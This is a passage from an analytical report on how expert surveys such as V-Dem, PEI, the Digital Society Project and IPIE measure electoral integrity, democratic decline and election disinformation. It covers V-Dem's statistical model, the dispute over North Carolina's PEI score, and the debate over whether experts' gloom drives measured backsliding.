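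The model starts from a latent score, *z*, the true level of some quality in a country at a given time. Nobody can observe *z* directly. Each expert perceives it with some random error:

perception = z + error

The typical size of an expert's error is σ. An expert with a small σ is reliable, and one with a very large σ gives ratings that are mostly noise.

The expert then has to turn the perception into one of the answers on the form. One V-Dem question asks whether an election was free from violence by people outside the government, with answers running from 0 (widespread violence) to 4 (peaceful). The model allows each expert to have personal cutoffs between the answers. An expert chooses a given answer when the perception lies between that expert's lower cutoff, L, and upper cutoff, U, for it. The probability of this is:

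P(answer) = Φ((U − z) / σ) − Φ((L − z) / σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The formula subtracts the chance that the expert's perception falls below the lower cutoff from the chance that it falls below the upper one.

Suppose *z* is 0.5 and two experts, A and B, each have a σ of 0.5. Expert A is lenient and answers 3 ("almost" free from violence) for any perception between 0 and 1. Expert B is stricter and answers 2 ("somewhat") for any perception between −0.2 and 0.8, and 3 only above 0.8.

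- A answers 3 with probability Φ(1) − Φ(−1), or about 0.68.
- B answers 2 with probability Φ(0.6) − Φ(−1.4), or about 0.64.

The experts will most likely answer 3 and 2. The simple average is 2.5, and the experts appear to disagree even though they see the country the same way. Once the cutoffs are known, A's answer implies a perception between 0 and 1, and B's implies one between −0.2 and 0.8. Any value from 0 to 0.8 fits both answers, including the true value of 0.5.

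Suppose B is careless, with a σ of 2. The probability that B answers 2 drops to about 0.20, and B's answers scatter over the whole scale, so the model gives B less weight. If we could see the experts' perceptions, the best estimate would weight each one by 1/σ², and A would count sixteen times as much as B. Pemstein and colleagues give the weight as 1/σ in one summary formula, but the program that computes the scores does not use that formula.

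The example took the cutoffs as given, but V-Dem has to estimate them from the ratings. This is fairly easy within a country, because several experts rate the same years, in many cases every year since 1900. If B rates one step below A in almost every year, B is probably stricter. Comparing experts between countries is much harder, because most rate only one country. V-Dem uses several kinds of evidence and assumptions to connect the countries' ratings.

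- Bridge coders rate a second country over a long period. Coppedge and colleagues put their number at about 600 in one passage and 700 in another, out of more than 5,000 experts over the life of the project.
- Lateral coders, about 350 experts, rated several extra countries for a single date, usually 1 January 2012.
- Anchoring vignettes, which V-Dem introduced in its 2015/2016 round, give experts from different countries the same invented cases to rate. V-Dem rewrites the vignettes that experts put in inconsistent order, and it replaced about a fifth of them in 2018. Researchers who survey experts on party positions use vignettes too, since, as De la Cerda et al. point out, it is hard to know whether the British Conservatives stand to the right of the US Republicans.
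- An assumption about cutoffs holds that experts on the same country have fairly similar ones, and that each country's typical cutoffs are not far from the world's. A few bridge coders can then supply information about a whole group.
- The starting estimate for each country and period is the experts' average rating, with more weight on ratings that they said they were confident about. The model moves away from it as the other evidence requires.

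Pemstein and colleagues use ratings of political killings in the Netherlands to show why the starting estimate matters. An earlier version of the model started every country from the world average. All the Dutch experts agreed that the country was free from political killings only in 2013 and 2014, yet the model lowered the score for those years because it had too little evidence linking Dutch experts to experts elsewhere. Starting each country from its own experts' average removed the drop. The drawback is that V-Dem's score stays close to an ordinary survey average where links between countries are scarce.

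Experts often give a stable country the same rating for decades. If V-Dem's model treated every year as a separate judgment, those experts would seem extremely reliable, so V-Dem merges any run of years in which no expert changed a rating into one observation.

The model produces a range of plausible values for each score. V-Dem publishes the middle value with a 68% interval, which has a 68% chance of containing the true score if the model is right. The interval widens when few experts answered or when they disagree in ways that their cutoffs can't explain. V-Dem advises users that a difference between two scores is not a result of measurement error when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is fairly loose, because if two estimates are independent and equally uncertain, and their intervals just fail to touch, the chance that the higher score really is higher is about 92%. Pemstein and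 colleagues call the rule reasonable but recommend calculating the probability of a change directly from the model's output.

PEI could not simply adopt this model. Its experts rate an election once, so it lacks the many years of ratings needed to estimate how strict each expert is. PEI would depend heavily on vignettes and on experts who rate several countries. Castanho Silva and Littvay think such models could make country averages comparable across regions, but they doubt the models would fix unequal slopes, which can distort statistical analyses that use the scores.

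### What a model of experts cannot correct

Every correction in V-Dem's model comes from comparing experts with one another, so the model cannot detect an error that they all share. Suppose each perception is the true value *z* plus a common error *b* plus random noise. The model can then estimate only the sum of *z* and *b* from the ratings. If *b* were the same for every country and year, it would not matter, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. But if all the experts on one country miss the same problem, that country gets too good a score, and the interval around the score is narrow because the experts agree.

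Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model largely assumes experts' only systematic errors are differences in cutoffs. V-Dem checks for odd ratings every year, and over ten years it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen experts. Most of these checks compare an expert's ratings with those of colleagues or with the expert's own past ratings.

The model can even give less weight to the one expert who is right. An expert's reliability score reflects how much their ratings randomly diverge from those of others who rate the same cases (Marquardt et al., 2019). For example, four experts on a country might judge a campaign by its television and newspapers, while a fifth, who has studied what AI assistants told voters, lowers the rating sharply for the latest election. The model cannot identify the fifth expert as better informed, so it would probably treat the low rating mainly as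 error, and the published score would fall less than it should. New problems that few experts have noticed are the most likely to be understated in this way.

Links between countries also remain incomplete. For some questions, one to three countries have no link to the rest of the ratings. Pemstein and colleagues write that they cannot completely rule out problems in comparing countries, and that they lack the data to fully model the differences between them.

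Another difficulty is that experts usually rate events whose outcome they already know. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys*, a study of V-Dem's individual ratings, found that experts disagreed significantly more about the periods before major democratic crises. This is consistent with the idea that knowing about a crisis changes how some experts remember the years before it, although disagreement alone does not show which experts are mistaken. PEI's experts also know who won, and often whether the losers accepted the result, so a bitter dispute over the count could lower the scores they give the campaign.

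Standards may also change over time. V-Dem's model assumes each expert uses the same cutoffs in every year. If experts everywhere read about deepfakes and became stricter about what counts as a healthy campaign, scores would fall in many countries at once even if voters were no worse informed than before. The model would record this as a real decline. Researchers disagree about whether something similar has already happened to ratings of democracy.

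## Disputed scores and disputed trends

Political scientists argued over a single PEI score before they argued over whether experts had become stricter about democracy. In December 2016, Andrew Reynolds (2016) published a newspaper column headed *North Carolina is no longer classified as a democracy*. Reynolds taught at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and had helped design the PEI survey.

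### North Carolina's 58

The PEI team had just scored the November 2016 elections in all fifty states and Washington, DC, using answers from more than 700 political scientists. North Carolina scored 58 out of 100. Reynolds wrote that this put the state alongside "authoritarian states and pseudo-democracies like Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone", and that no country had ever scored as low as North Carolina's 7 for district boundaries.

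Much of the column relied on serious facts that readers could check without the survey. One party had won a veto-proof majority in the legislature with about half of the vote, and 76 of the 170 sitting legislators had faced no opponent from the other party. After losing the governorship, the majority party had used the legislature to take powers from the incoming governor. Reynolds also named Freedom House, V-Dem and Polity (a long-running dataset on political regimes) as the most respected measures of democracy, but cited no score from any of them for North Carolina.

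Garcia (2016), in *North Carolina is no longer a democracy, report says*, reported in the British *Independent* that the state had scored 7 out of 10 for its laws and voter registration, but Reynolds had written 7 out of 100 for district boundaries. PEI scores elections and does not classify governments as democracies or non-democracies, so the classification was Reynolds's own.

On 2 January 2017, Gelman (2017), a statistician at Columbia University, objected on a blog. Twelve states had scored lower than North Carolina, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. More damagingly, PEI's 2014 report had given North Korea 65.3 and Cuba 65.6, both higher than the 2016 scores of at least 27 of the 50 states. North Korea ranked 65th of 127 countries, well ahead of Bulgaria and Romania. It scored 78 for campaign media, 83 for voter registration and 80 for results.

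Only two people had answered for North Korea, and the project dropped the country from its 2015 report. Norris, its founding director, gave two reasons. In the formal reply, *Constructing expert indices measuring electoral integrity*, posted on Gelman's blog the same day, Norris (2017) wrote that there had been too few responses. In the comments, Norris cited problems with the experts. A reader pointed out that Mauritania and Slovenia also had two respondents each and had stayed in. Dropping a country because its score is unbelievable can be sensible, but it makes the index depend on its makers' opinion of each country, and it catches only glaring errors, so a score 15 points too high for a less notorious government would have passed.

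The formula was also at fault. Critics thought that tidy administration should not earn a good score for an election without a real choice. Norris defended the unweighted sum of 49 items by arguing that governments cheat in different ways. Some ban parties, while others intimidate opponents, redraw districts or control the media, and "any single 'break in the chain' undermines integrity". This is a fair reason not to give legal bans extra weight, but it is hard to reconcile with adding up the items. Three of the 49 questions concerned district boundaries, and North Carolina's score of 7 on them was the worst PEI had ever recorded. If the state had scored 100 on them, its overall score would have risen by only 93 × 3/49, or less than six points, to about 64.

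Scoring each place by its weakest stage would have made the comparison even stranger. North Korea's lowest stage score was 53, for both electoral laws and the voting process, so it would have scored at least 46 points higher than North Carolina. No formula could have fixed the comparison, because the two North Korean respondents had given every stage middling or good marks.

Even with better answers from North Korea, the league table would have been misleading, since specialists on American states and specialists on Cuba may not share a standard. The margin of error was also large. Seven hundred answers across 51 places is about 14 each, which gives a margin of about 12 points either way if experts' scores vary as much as the last section assumed. New York scored 61, so its lead over North Carolina meant very little. Norris made the same point about modest differences in general. This point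 weakens both Gelman's list of twelve worse states and Reynolds's comparison with Cuba.

Norris also pointed to PEI's agreement with other measures. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with a combined Freedom House and Polity measure across 151 countries, and at 0.82 with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy across 140. Squaring these correlations shows that PEI shares 58% and 67% of its variation with the two measures, so it could still have very large errors in single countries. But Norris also insisted that electoral integrity is "far from equivalent" to liberal democracy. If so, a strong correlation with measures of democracy is only indirect evidence that PEI measures integrity.

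In the comments, Gelman argued that there is no need to survey forty experts if any real expert can say what happened in an election. If experts' answers are subjective, he argued, a larger sample is not enough, because those who reply may differ from those who don't and may all lean the same way. Another commenter, who had run expert estimates for a government agency, suggested letting experts revise their ratings after seeing the combined result. Norris replied that this can lead to group-think, in which the conventional wisdom crowds out a dissenter who is right.

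### Integrity is not the absence of fraud

North Carolina's score of 7 for district boundaries is compatible with an honest count of every ballot. Public discussion of PEI has often blurred the difference between low integrity scores and fraud. PEI's makers presented early results for 66 countries on the Monkey Cage, a political science blog, in a post tagged "election fraud". EVIC, an election research centre at Reed College in Oregon, objected that the project had measured experts' perceptions of integrity, not fraud. The United States ranked fairly low because experts disliked its district lines and campaign finance system, neither of which involves casting false ballots or changing a count.

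A measure of fraud needs evidence of particular acts, such as votes cast in the names of dead people or tallies altered between the polling station and the capital. PEI includes a question about whether fraudulent votes were cast, but the answers are experts' impressions, and experts may rate an election highly if its fraud was well hidden. A measure of fraud also wouldn't count a chatbot's unintentional error about the polling date, however many voters it misled.

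### The argument over democratic decline

A larger dispute began in 2023, over whether democracy had really declined around the world. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, noted that most evidence of decline came from indices that rely on experts' judgment. They gathered indicators on which informed people should agree, such as whether the governing party lost an election, and found little sign of decline over the previous decade:

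- Governing parties had lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s.
- The winners' average share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen.
- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to get round it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend.
- More journalists were in jail than in the early 2000s, although killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

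Little and Meng suggested that heavy news coverage of threats to democracy might have made experts gloomier. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus any change in the error that all experts share. They accepted that democracy had declined in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela, and argued only that the evidence for a global decline was not strong enough. Treisman, in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agreed that objective evidence shows a much more limited problem than many people believe.

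One objection is that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that such indicators miss, such as harassing broadcasters or packing election commissions while still holding a vote. Little and Meng replied that if these methods worked, incumbents would be winning more often, and they are not. This is a good answer if democracy is defined mainly by whether governments lose elections. It is weaker under a broader definition, because a government can damage the press badly and still lose.

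The fullest reply came from Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other scholars associated with V-Dem, who were defending their own data but also knew it best. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* criticised the index Little and Meng had built from twelve indicators. The index gives a missing term limit the same weight as a complete lack of voting rights, much as PEI weights every item equally. For 43% of the country-years, a quarter or more of the indicators were missing. Coding factual indicators also requires judgment. In one of the datasets Little and Meng used, two people coding the same election agreed 83% of the time on average, and as little as 58% on some questions. Little and Meng had said that their index only summarised trends and should not replace existing indices.

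Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs of what they called "bad-vibes bias" in V-Dem's ratings. The table gives their four tests and the main weakness of each.

| If experts had become gloomier | What Knutsen and colleagues found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores would fall almost everywhere | From 2012 to 2022, 32 countries fell significantly, 11 rose and more than 100 did neither | Gloom may affect some countries more than others |
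| Experts would lower their own earlier ratings | Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any score in 2019 or later, with no lean towards pessimism | An expert who becomes stricter but leaves old ratings alone produces a false decline |
| Countries' scores would move together | Changes from one year to the next are, if anything, more varied than they used to be | A slow shift over ten years would hardly affect yearly changes |
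| Experts would disagree in a regular pattern | They did not on election boycotts, but on whether elections were free and fair they disagreed more about recent years | If all experts share the gloom, they agree |

The result on individual countries is the most persuasive. The declines were also concentrated in certain subjects, such as censorship and repression of civil society, while ratings of vote buying and of election commissions' capacity were among the least likely to fall. If experts had simply become more pessimistic in general, the declines would probably have affected more subjects. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's statistical model would probably not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter in the same years.

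*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) reached a result closer to Little and Meng's, although three of its four researchers have also worked on V-Dem. They used easily observed features of a country to predict its score on each major index. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less sharply than some of the published ones, and Weitzel and colleagues concluded that average democracy had shown "a stasis or—at most—a modest decline". Freedom House's ratings fitted the observable facts worst.

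Part of the disagreement is about whether to weight countries by population. V-Dem's starkest claims use population-weighted averages, so a decline in India counts for far more than an improvement in a small state. Little and Meng's own index also fell from about 2018 when they weighted it by population, although the fall depended heavily on how they scored India and China. They later wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle how global democracy had changed.

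### Later tests of gloomy experts

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) tested whether V-Dem had recruited unusually pessimistic experts. It used surveys by Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists and the American public about democracy. In 2023, 544 scholars rated the United States and a random selection of other countries, then answered questions about V-Dem. Forty-four had served as V-Dem experts, 16 had been invited but had not taken part, and the rest had never been invited. On average, the invited scholars rated 12 of 13 countries higher than the uninvited scholars did. Scholars willing to work for V-Dem rated all 13 higher than those who were unwilling.

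The test indicates that biased recruitment is unlikely, at least among scholars at American universities. It cannot detect pessimism shared by the whole profession, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, because V-Dem's experts would appear no more pessimistic than their colleagues.

The most direct test is an experiment on V-Dem's own experts. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 of them, about a fifth of those who took part in V-Dem's 2024 round. Of those surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined around the world over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country.

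To test whether gloom about global democracy makes experts judge their own country more harshly, Marquardt and colleagues asked roughly half of the experts about global democracy first and the rest about their own country first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group asked about the world first gave the trend in local democracy an average rating of 0.31, against 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.02. The survey also asked about trends in restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with democracy. On that question, the group asked about the world first was significantly gloomier, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep judgments in their field separate from their general mood. It also shows that a question about global democracy can shift answers on a topic where people have only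 a vague impression.

The experiment can't settle the matter, because moving one question is a mild treatment. Experts who have read about democratic decline for ten years already have it in mind, whichever question comes first.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared experts' views with the ratings the same experts had given V-Dem for 2012 and 2023, and describe the link with global pessimism as small. It is small compared with the whole rating scale, but so is the decline it might explain. The experts averaged 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 means that global democracy stayed the same. For liberal democracy indicators, each extra point on that scale went with a 0.09 higher change in an expert's ratings. Moving the average expert from 0.18 to neutral would thus go with a change about 0.03 higher (0.32 × 0.09). The average change in those ratings between 2012 and 2023 was −0.03.

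This does not show that pessimism caused the decline. Experts who watched democracy weaken at home may have concluded that the world was going the same way, and their ratings were more strongly linked to their views of local trends than to their views of global ones. A modest bias could still account for a modest average fall, but the large falls in particular countries are much harder to explain this way.

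### Officials, the public and observers

Researchers can also check experts' assessments against those of other people who observed the same election. Garnett and James (2020), in *Measuring Electoral Integrity*, used two surveys of about 1,800 election officials in 31 countries, with jobs ranging from registering voters to counting ballots. They argued that officials pick up practical knowledge that outsiders lack, such as which step in registration tends to fail. They compared officials' assessments with those of experts and the public, and concluded that officials provide a reliable measure of electoral integrity.

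Election officials' assessments have biases of their own. Garnett and James found that gender and job satisfaction affected how officials rated elections, and officials are also judging their own work. Their agreement with experts is reassuring about registration and counting, but less so about the campaign, because running a polling station gives them no special knowledge of what voters read on their phones.

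People can report what they saw of an election, but their opinions of it depend partly on whether their side won. The public's ratings also covered a narrower range than experts' ratings in Bright Line Watch's October 2022 surveys. American experts and the public ranked a set of countries in almost the same order, with Canada first and North Korea last, but the experts' averages ran from 2 to 84 out of 100 and the public's from 18 to 59. The experts' score of 2 for North Korea is far below PEI's 65.3, though the experts were rating democracy rather than electoral integrity.

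The same held for 30 principles of American democracy in 2023. Only 9% of experts thought the country fully or mostly met the standard of unbiased electoral districts, but 90% thought it did for government statistics free of political influence. Among the public, the share ranged from 15% to 56% across the principles. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues suggest that many citizens answer every question from a general impression. If so, a public survey could show that people had lost confidence in an election, but not whether disinformation, a slow count or something else was the cause.

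The comparison also counts against the idea that experts are alarmists. They consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did, and the gap was widest in 2023. But their judgments were much closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. Across the 30 principles, the correlation between expert and Democratic ratings stayed near 0.80 from 2017 to 2023, while Republicans and experts moved far apart. That could mean that Republicans changed their minds, or that experts and Democrats share a view of events that Republicans do not. If experts and Democrats follow similar news, their agreement does little to confirm either group's ratings.

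Observers watch an election in person and apply written standards, so their agreement with the experts would be more independent evidence. EVIC notes that ODIHR's observers share the experts' complaints about American district lines and campaign finance. That supports the low scores on those two stages, where anyone can examine the rules. It doesn't support the overall score, or the scores for stages where both experts and observers depend on press reports.

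### A shared mood can look like a trend

Anyone who starts an expert measure of the information environment now will face the hardest form of this problem, because experts' concern about AI and disinformation may rise faster than the harm does. If alarming headlines alone led one PEI expert in four to choose an answer one step worse, the score for that question would fall by about six points out of 100.

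Replacing the experts with AI models would not remove the problem. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models rate one year of V-Dem indicators. The ratings mostly matched the experts', but where they differed, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other too generous. Weidmann and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance in which direction a given model will err. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose a more limited use, in which a model collects referenced background facts and experts check them before giving a rating. V-Dem's experts do not currently record the facts behind their scores, so nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects a new event or a change in the experts' mood.

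Vignettes, or descriptions of invented campaigns, would help with part of the problem. If experts rated the same vignette every year and their ratings fell, their standards must have become stricter, and the survey's makers could correct for it. But vignettes cannot show whether news coverage of every fake video has given experts an exaggerated picture of the real campaign. That requires evidence that does not come from experts, such as a test of whether voters know the election date or a count of false posts in a random sample.

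Counts can also become misleading over time. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a fraud test that examines the second digits of reported vote totals, because people who invent numbers tend to repeat certain digits. Once researchers had discussed the test publicly, a government could pass it by randomising those digits. People who spread false election content could similarly adapt to a published counting method, and the count would then improve even though voters were no better informed.

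## What existing expert indices record about campaign information

PEI's experts rate seven statements about campaign media. Two of them, on disinformation and on public debate, were added only in 2023 and come closest to the problems AI could cause for voters. None of PEI's core statements mentions AI, so an expert who thinks fake videos or chatbots damaged a campaign can record this only by rating a broader statement.

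### PEI's campaign-media statements

The table shows the weight of each statement from Garnett and colleagues' questionnaire in the concept index, PEI's preferred overall score. The pre-2023 weights apply to elections that experts rated without the newer questions.

| Statement | Asked since | In the published media score | Weight before 2023 | Weight since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The media provided balanced election news | 2012 | Yes | 6.3% | 2.8% |
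| TV news favoured the governing party | 2012 | Yes | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Parties and candidates had fair access to broadcasts and advertising | 2012 | Yes | About 2.5% | About 2% |
| Journalists provided fair coverage | 2012 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Social media were used to expose electoral fraud | 2012 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Disinformation or misinformation was spread on social media | 2023 | No | Not asked | 2.8% |
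| There was informed public deliberation about key issues | 2023 | No | Not asked | 8.3% |

The disinformation statement is one of three narrow indicators within one of the three broad indicators of deliberation, which is one of four principles, so its weight is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/36. If every expert on an election moved from the best answer to the worst, the score for this statement would fall from 100 to 0, but the overall index would fall by less than three points and the 62-question additive index by 1.6. The statement on informed debate has a broad indicator to itself, so its weight is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the same change in answers would lower the overall index by about eight points.

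Garnett and colleagues calculate the stage scores in their country table from the older questions only, so experts' answers about disinformation don't affect a country's published media score. The dataset also has a version of the media score that includes the newer statements, and the average answer to each question. The average answer to the disinformation question is the most useful figure for following disinformation through PEI.

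Across all elections in 2024, adding the two new statements lowered the average media score from 48 to 45. If the media score is a simple average of its questions, the two new statements averaged about 38, since 5 × 48 + 2 × 37.5 = 7 × 45. Because the published figures are rounded, the true average could be from about 34 to 41.

Part of that low score may come from the wording. Taken literally, the statement that disinformation "was spread on social media" is true of nearly every election in a country where people use social media. Experts who read it this way will strongly agree every time, so their answers won't distinguish a campaign with a few false posts from one with millions. Other experts will take it to mean "spread a lot" and apply their own idea of how much that is. Under either reading, the answers don't show how many voters saw or believed the false posts.

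PEI's older statement about social media treats its use to expose electoral fraud as good practice, so an expert who strongly disagrees because there was no fraud to expose gives the worst score on that question. That lowers the expert's five-question media score by 20 points compared with strong agreement. Experts can avoid this by choosing "not applicable", but some may not. Fabricated videos could also distort the answers, because an expert who mistook a fake video of ballot-stuffing for a real one might raise the score.

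### The United States in 2024

The US presidential election of November 2024 received 31 expert responses, more than the latest election in any other country. The experts gave it 44 for campaign media and 80 for the vote count, and its overall score on the concept index was 54. Only district boundaries (17), electoral laws (40) and campaign finance (40) scored lower than campaign media.

Garnett and colleagues list the media among the election's main weaknesses and mention concerns about disinformation throughout the campaign. The score of 44 can't support the point about disinformation, because it comes entirely from the five older questions, none of which covers it. The deliberation score of 49 does include the disinformation statement, but combines it with others on balanced news, television bias, informed debate and whether voters had a genuine choice.

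If all 31 experts had answered one step worse on both new statements, the overall score would have fallen by about 2.8 points (25/36 + 25/12). That is well within the likely margin of error for 31 experts, so even in PEI's best-covered recent election, a marked change in experts' views of disinformation and debate would be hard to see in the overall score.

### The break in 2023

The new statements also make it harder to compare deliberation scores from before and after 2023. For example, an election might score 40 for balanced news, 40 for television bias and 80 for genuine choice. Under the older questions, deliberation is the average of news (40) and choice (80), which is 60. If the next election gets the same answers, plus 20 for disinformation and 40 for informed debate, the information indicator becomes (40 + 40 + 20)/3, or 33, and deliberation becomes (33 + 80 + 40)/3, or 51. The new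 statements alone lower the score by nine points.

The 2023 change to the questionnaire affects some of the declines that Garnett and colleagues report. They found that the United States fell on all four principles between the 2022 midterms and 2024, most notably on participation and deliberation. Questions from 2023 carry four-ninths of the weight in deliberation and more than half in participation, so some of the fall may come from the new questionnaire. Garnett and colleagues also treat Austria's deliberation score of 61 in September 2024 as evidence of a weaker media environment, but Austria's previous national election also came before the questionnaire changed.

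The declines may still be real. ODIHR had raised concerns about disinformation on social media before the Austrian vote. The dataset allows a fairer test that compares only the questions experts answered both times. That comparison would leave out disinformation, which PEI's core questions can only track from 2023 onwards.

### False information from governments and parties

The Digital Society Project asks who spreads false information and how often. It uses V-Dem's network of experts and its statistical model, and Facebook paid for the initial data collection. In March 2026, Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, described ratings for every year from 2000 to 2025. Six of the questions concern false information or misleading viewpoints on social media:

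- how often the government and its agents spread them to influence their own population
- how often the government and its agents spread them to influence people abroad
- how often major parties and candidates spread them to influence their own population
- how often major parties and candidates spread them to influence people abroad
- how routinely foreign governments spread them to influence the country's politics
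- how routinely foreign governments use paid advertisements to do so

All six questions have the same answer scale, on which a higher number is better.

| Answer | How often | On which key political issues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extremely often | All |
| 1 | Often | Many |
| 2 | About half the time | Some, but not others |
| 3 | Rarely | Only a few |
| 4 | Never, or almost never | None |

This scale is more informative than PEI's single statement because experts have to name an actor and choose among described levels. But it ties frequency to the number of issues, so it can understate how often an actor spreads false information about only a few issues. If a government floods social media with one lie about one issue every day for a year, it is spreading false information extremely often, but an expert who follows the description of issues would choose 3, the second-best answer. This matters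 for AI-generated content because using AI to make a thousand versions of the same false claim increases the volume without adding any issues.

The phrase "misleading viewpoints" is also open to interpretation. Parties present their opponents' records unfairly in most campaigns, so an expert who counts this as misleading will give harsh ratings almost everywhere, while one who counts only provable falsehoods will be much more lenient. V-Dem's model can correct for such differences in strictness where it has enough ratings to estimate them.

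Each Digital Society Project rating covers a calendar year, not a campaign. Bulgaria held parliamentary elections in both June and October 2024, and PEI scored the October election lower than the June one. The project has only one rating per question for Bulgaria in 2024, so it can't show whether false information was worse before one of the votes. Its ratings for 2025 came out in March 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, the ratings covering the November 2026 US midterms will appear in spring 2027.

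The project reports each score in several versions. The main one is a continuous score, typically between −5 and 5, with 0 near the average for all countries and years. Another converts this back to the 0–4 scale. If the model gives a country a 90% chance of belonging in category 4 and a 10% chance of belonging in category 3, the converted score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3, or 3.9.

Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using scores based on three or fewer experts. They also warn that estimates can shift slightly between releases as experts join or leave, so anyone studying a trend should take all the years from the same release. In the 2026 release, the model's repeated simulations did not settle on consistent cutoffs between answers to the question on foreign governments' advertisements. Mechkova and colleagues consider the country scores relatively safe in such cases, but they need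 more care than the scores for the other five questions.

### AI in the 2026 codebook

The 2026 codebook does not mention AI in its questions, its instructions to experts or its glossary. Its examples of social media still include Friendster and Google+, which closed years ago.

The omission has some advantages. A false post from a party counts the same whether a volunteer or an AI model wrote it, and voters who believe it are equally misled. The same six questions have appeared in every release since 2019, so this series has no break like PEI's in 2023. If AI leads parties to spread falsehoods about more subjects, and experts notice, the scores should fall.

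But the six questions cover only governments, major parties and candidates. They leave out people who generate fake election news to earn advertising money, and small parties that win few seats or votes. They also leave out AI assistants, because the assistants' errors do not spread through social media and usually no government or party is behind them.

The project's questions on online news would not fill this gap because they concern domestic outlets, which the codebook defines by country of origin. The *New York Times* website, for example, is domestic media in the United States but not in India. By that definition, an Indian voter who gets election news from an American company's AI assistant is using a foreign source, which experts rating India's online media would have no reason to consider.

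The project's broader coverage is still useful because it includes how often the government shuts down social media and how heavily it censors political posts. If Mauritius had kept its social media ban in November 2024, a researcher could have seen any improvement in the false information ratings alongside a worse shutdown rating. PEI has no core question on shutdowns.

### Yearly surveys of researchers' expectations

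The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, has surveyed researchers around the world about the state of the information environment every year since 2023. Its *Expert Survey on the Global Information Environment 2024* (2024) reports responses from 412 researchers in 66 countries, collected in June 2024.

IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) reports the next year's survey, which 438 researchers from 76 countries answered between 12 June and 7 July 2025. Of these, 72% expected conditions to worsen, up from 63% in 2024 and 54% in 2023. Three-quarters called the lack of accountability of digital platforms a big or extreme threat. Researchers still agreed that accuracy and diversity are the core features of a healthy information environment, which would be a useful starting point for designing an index.

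The Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026), a notice for the launch on 16 September, reports that 470 researchers from 71 countries took part. Three in four expected things to get worse over the next year, the highest share so far. Unaccountable platforms remained a bigger concern than generative AI, although concern about AI, especially AI-generated video, was growing. The survey also covered AI summaries in search results, including their effects on traffic to news sites and on the range of viewpoints people see.

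These percentages measure how many researchers are pessimistic, not the information environment itself or the size of the decline they expect. If 72 of 100 researchers expected a slight decline and the other 28 expected a large improvement, the headline would still be that 72% expected things to get worse, even though the average forecast would be for improvement.

Checking whether the 54% who expected decline in 2023 were right would require a separate measure of the information environment, made the same way in 2023 and 2024. The rising share who expect decline can't serve as that measure, because researchers could become more pessimistic every year while conditions stayed the same.

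Some of the change could also come from who answered. IPIE finds its respondents through research articles, professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations, and only 17% of those it invited in 2025 replied. If the samples were random, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about six points between two surveys of this size. The rise from 63% to 72% is larger than that, but the rise from 72% to about 75% is not. However, the samples are not random, and the number of countries has also changed each year. Each researcher counts equally, so the results will look worse in a year when more people from troubled countries reply.

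Researchers' own circumstances may also make their answers about the wider environment more pessimistic. In 2025, 34% reported censoring themselves on social media because of career worries, and 23% feared losing funding. These working conditions should be taken seriously in their own right.

IPIE's ranking of threats is probably more useful than its headline finding. The same respondents compare platforms with generative AI in one questionnaire, so general pessimism should affect both answers. The ranking shows which threat worries researchers more, but it cannot show which does more harm.

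### How far disinformation experts agree

PEI relies on scholars of elections, many of whom may know little about how false content spreads. Disinformation specialists would be an obvious addition to an expert panel, provided that different kinds of specialist judge in similar ways. In *On the same page?*, Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026) surveyed 92 such specialists in Europe between January and May 2025, of whom 47 were academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists. The researchers reached them through the European Digital Media Observatory, a network co-founded by the European Commission.

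The experts rated six statements about the risks of AI-generated disinformation on a seven-point scale. Nine in ten agreed that it would cause confusion about what is real and what is fake, and 69% agreed that it would undermine democratic debate. Most also agreed that fear of it is a familiar kind of panic about new technology, but a third disagreed. Thirty-two percent chose the neutral answer on whether it would disrupt political decision-making. Experts can therefore believe both that AI-generated disinformation is a real risk and that people exaggerate it.

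Academics, fact-checkers and journalists differed significantly on only one of the six statements. Journalists were more inclined to think that people will stop believing anything they see, with an average of 5.8 against 4.9 for academics and 4.6 for fact-checkers. The survey included only 16 journalists, so it could easily have missed smaller disagreements on the other five statements. Answers had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4, which means the true gap between journalists and fact-checkers would have to be about 1.2 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

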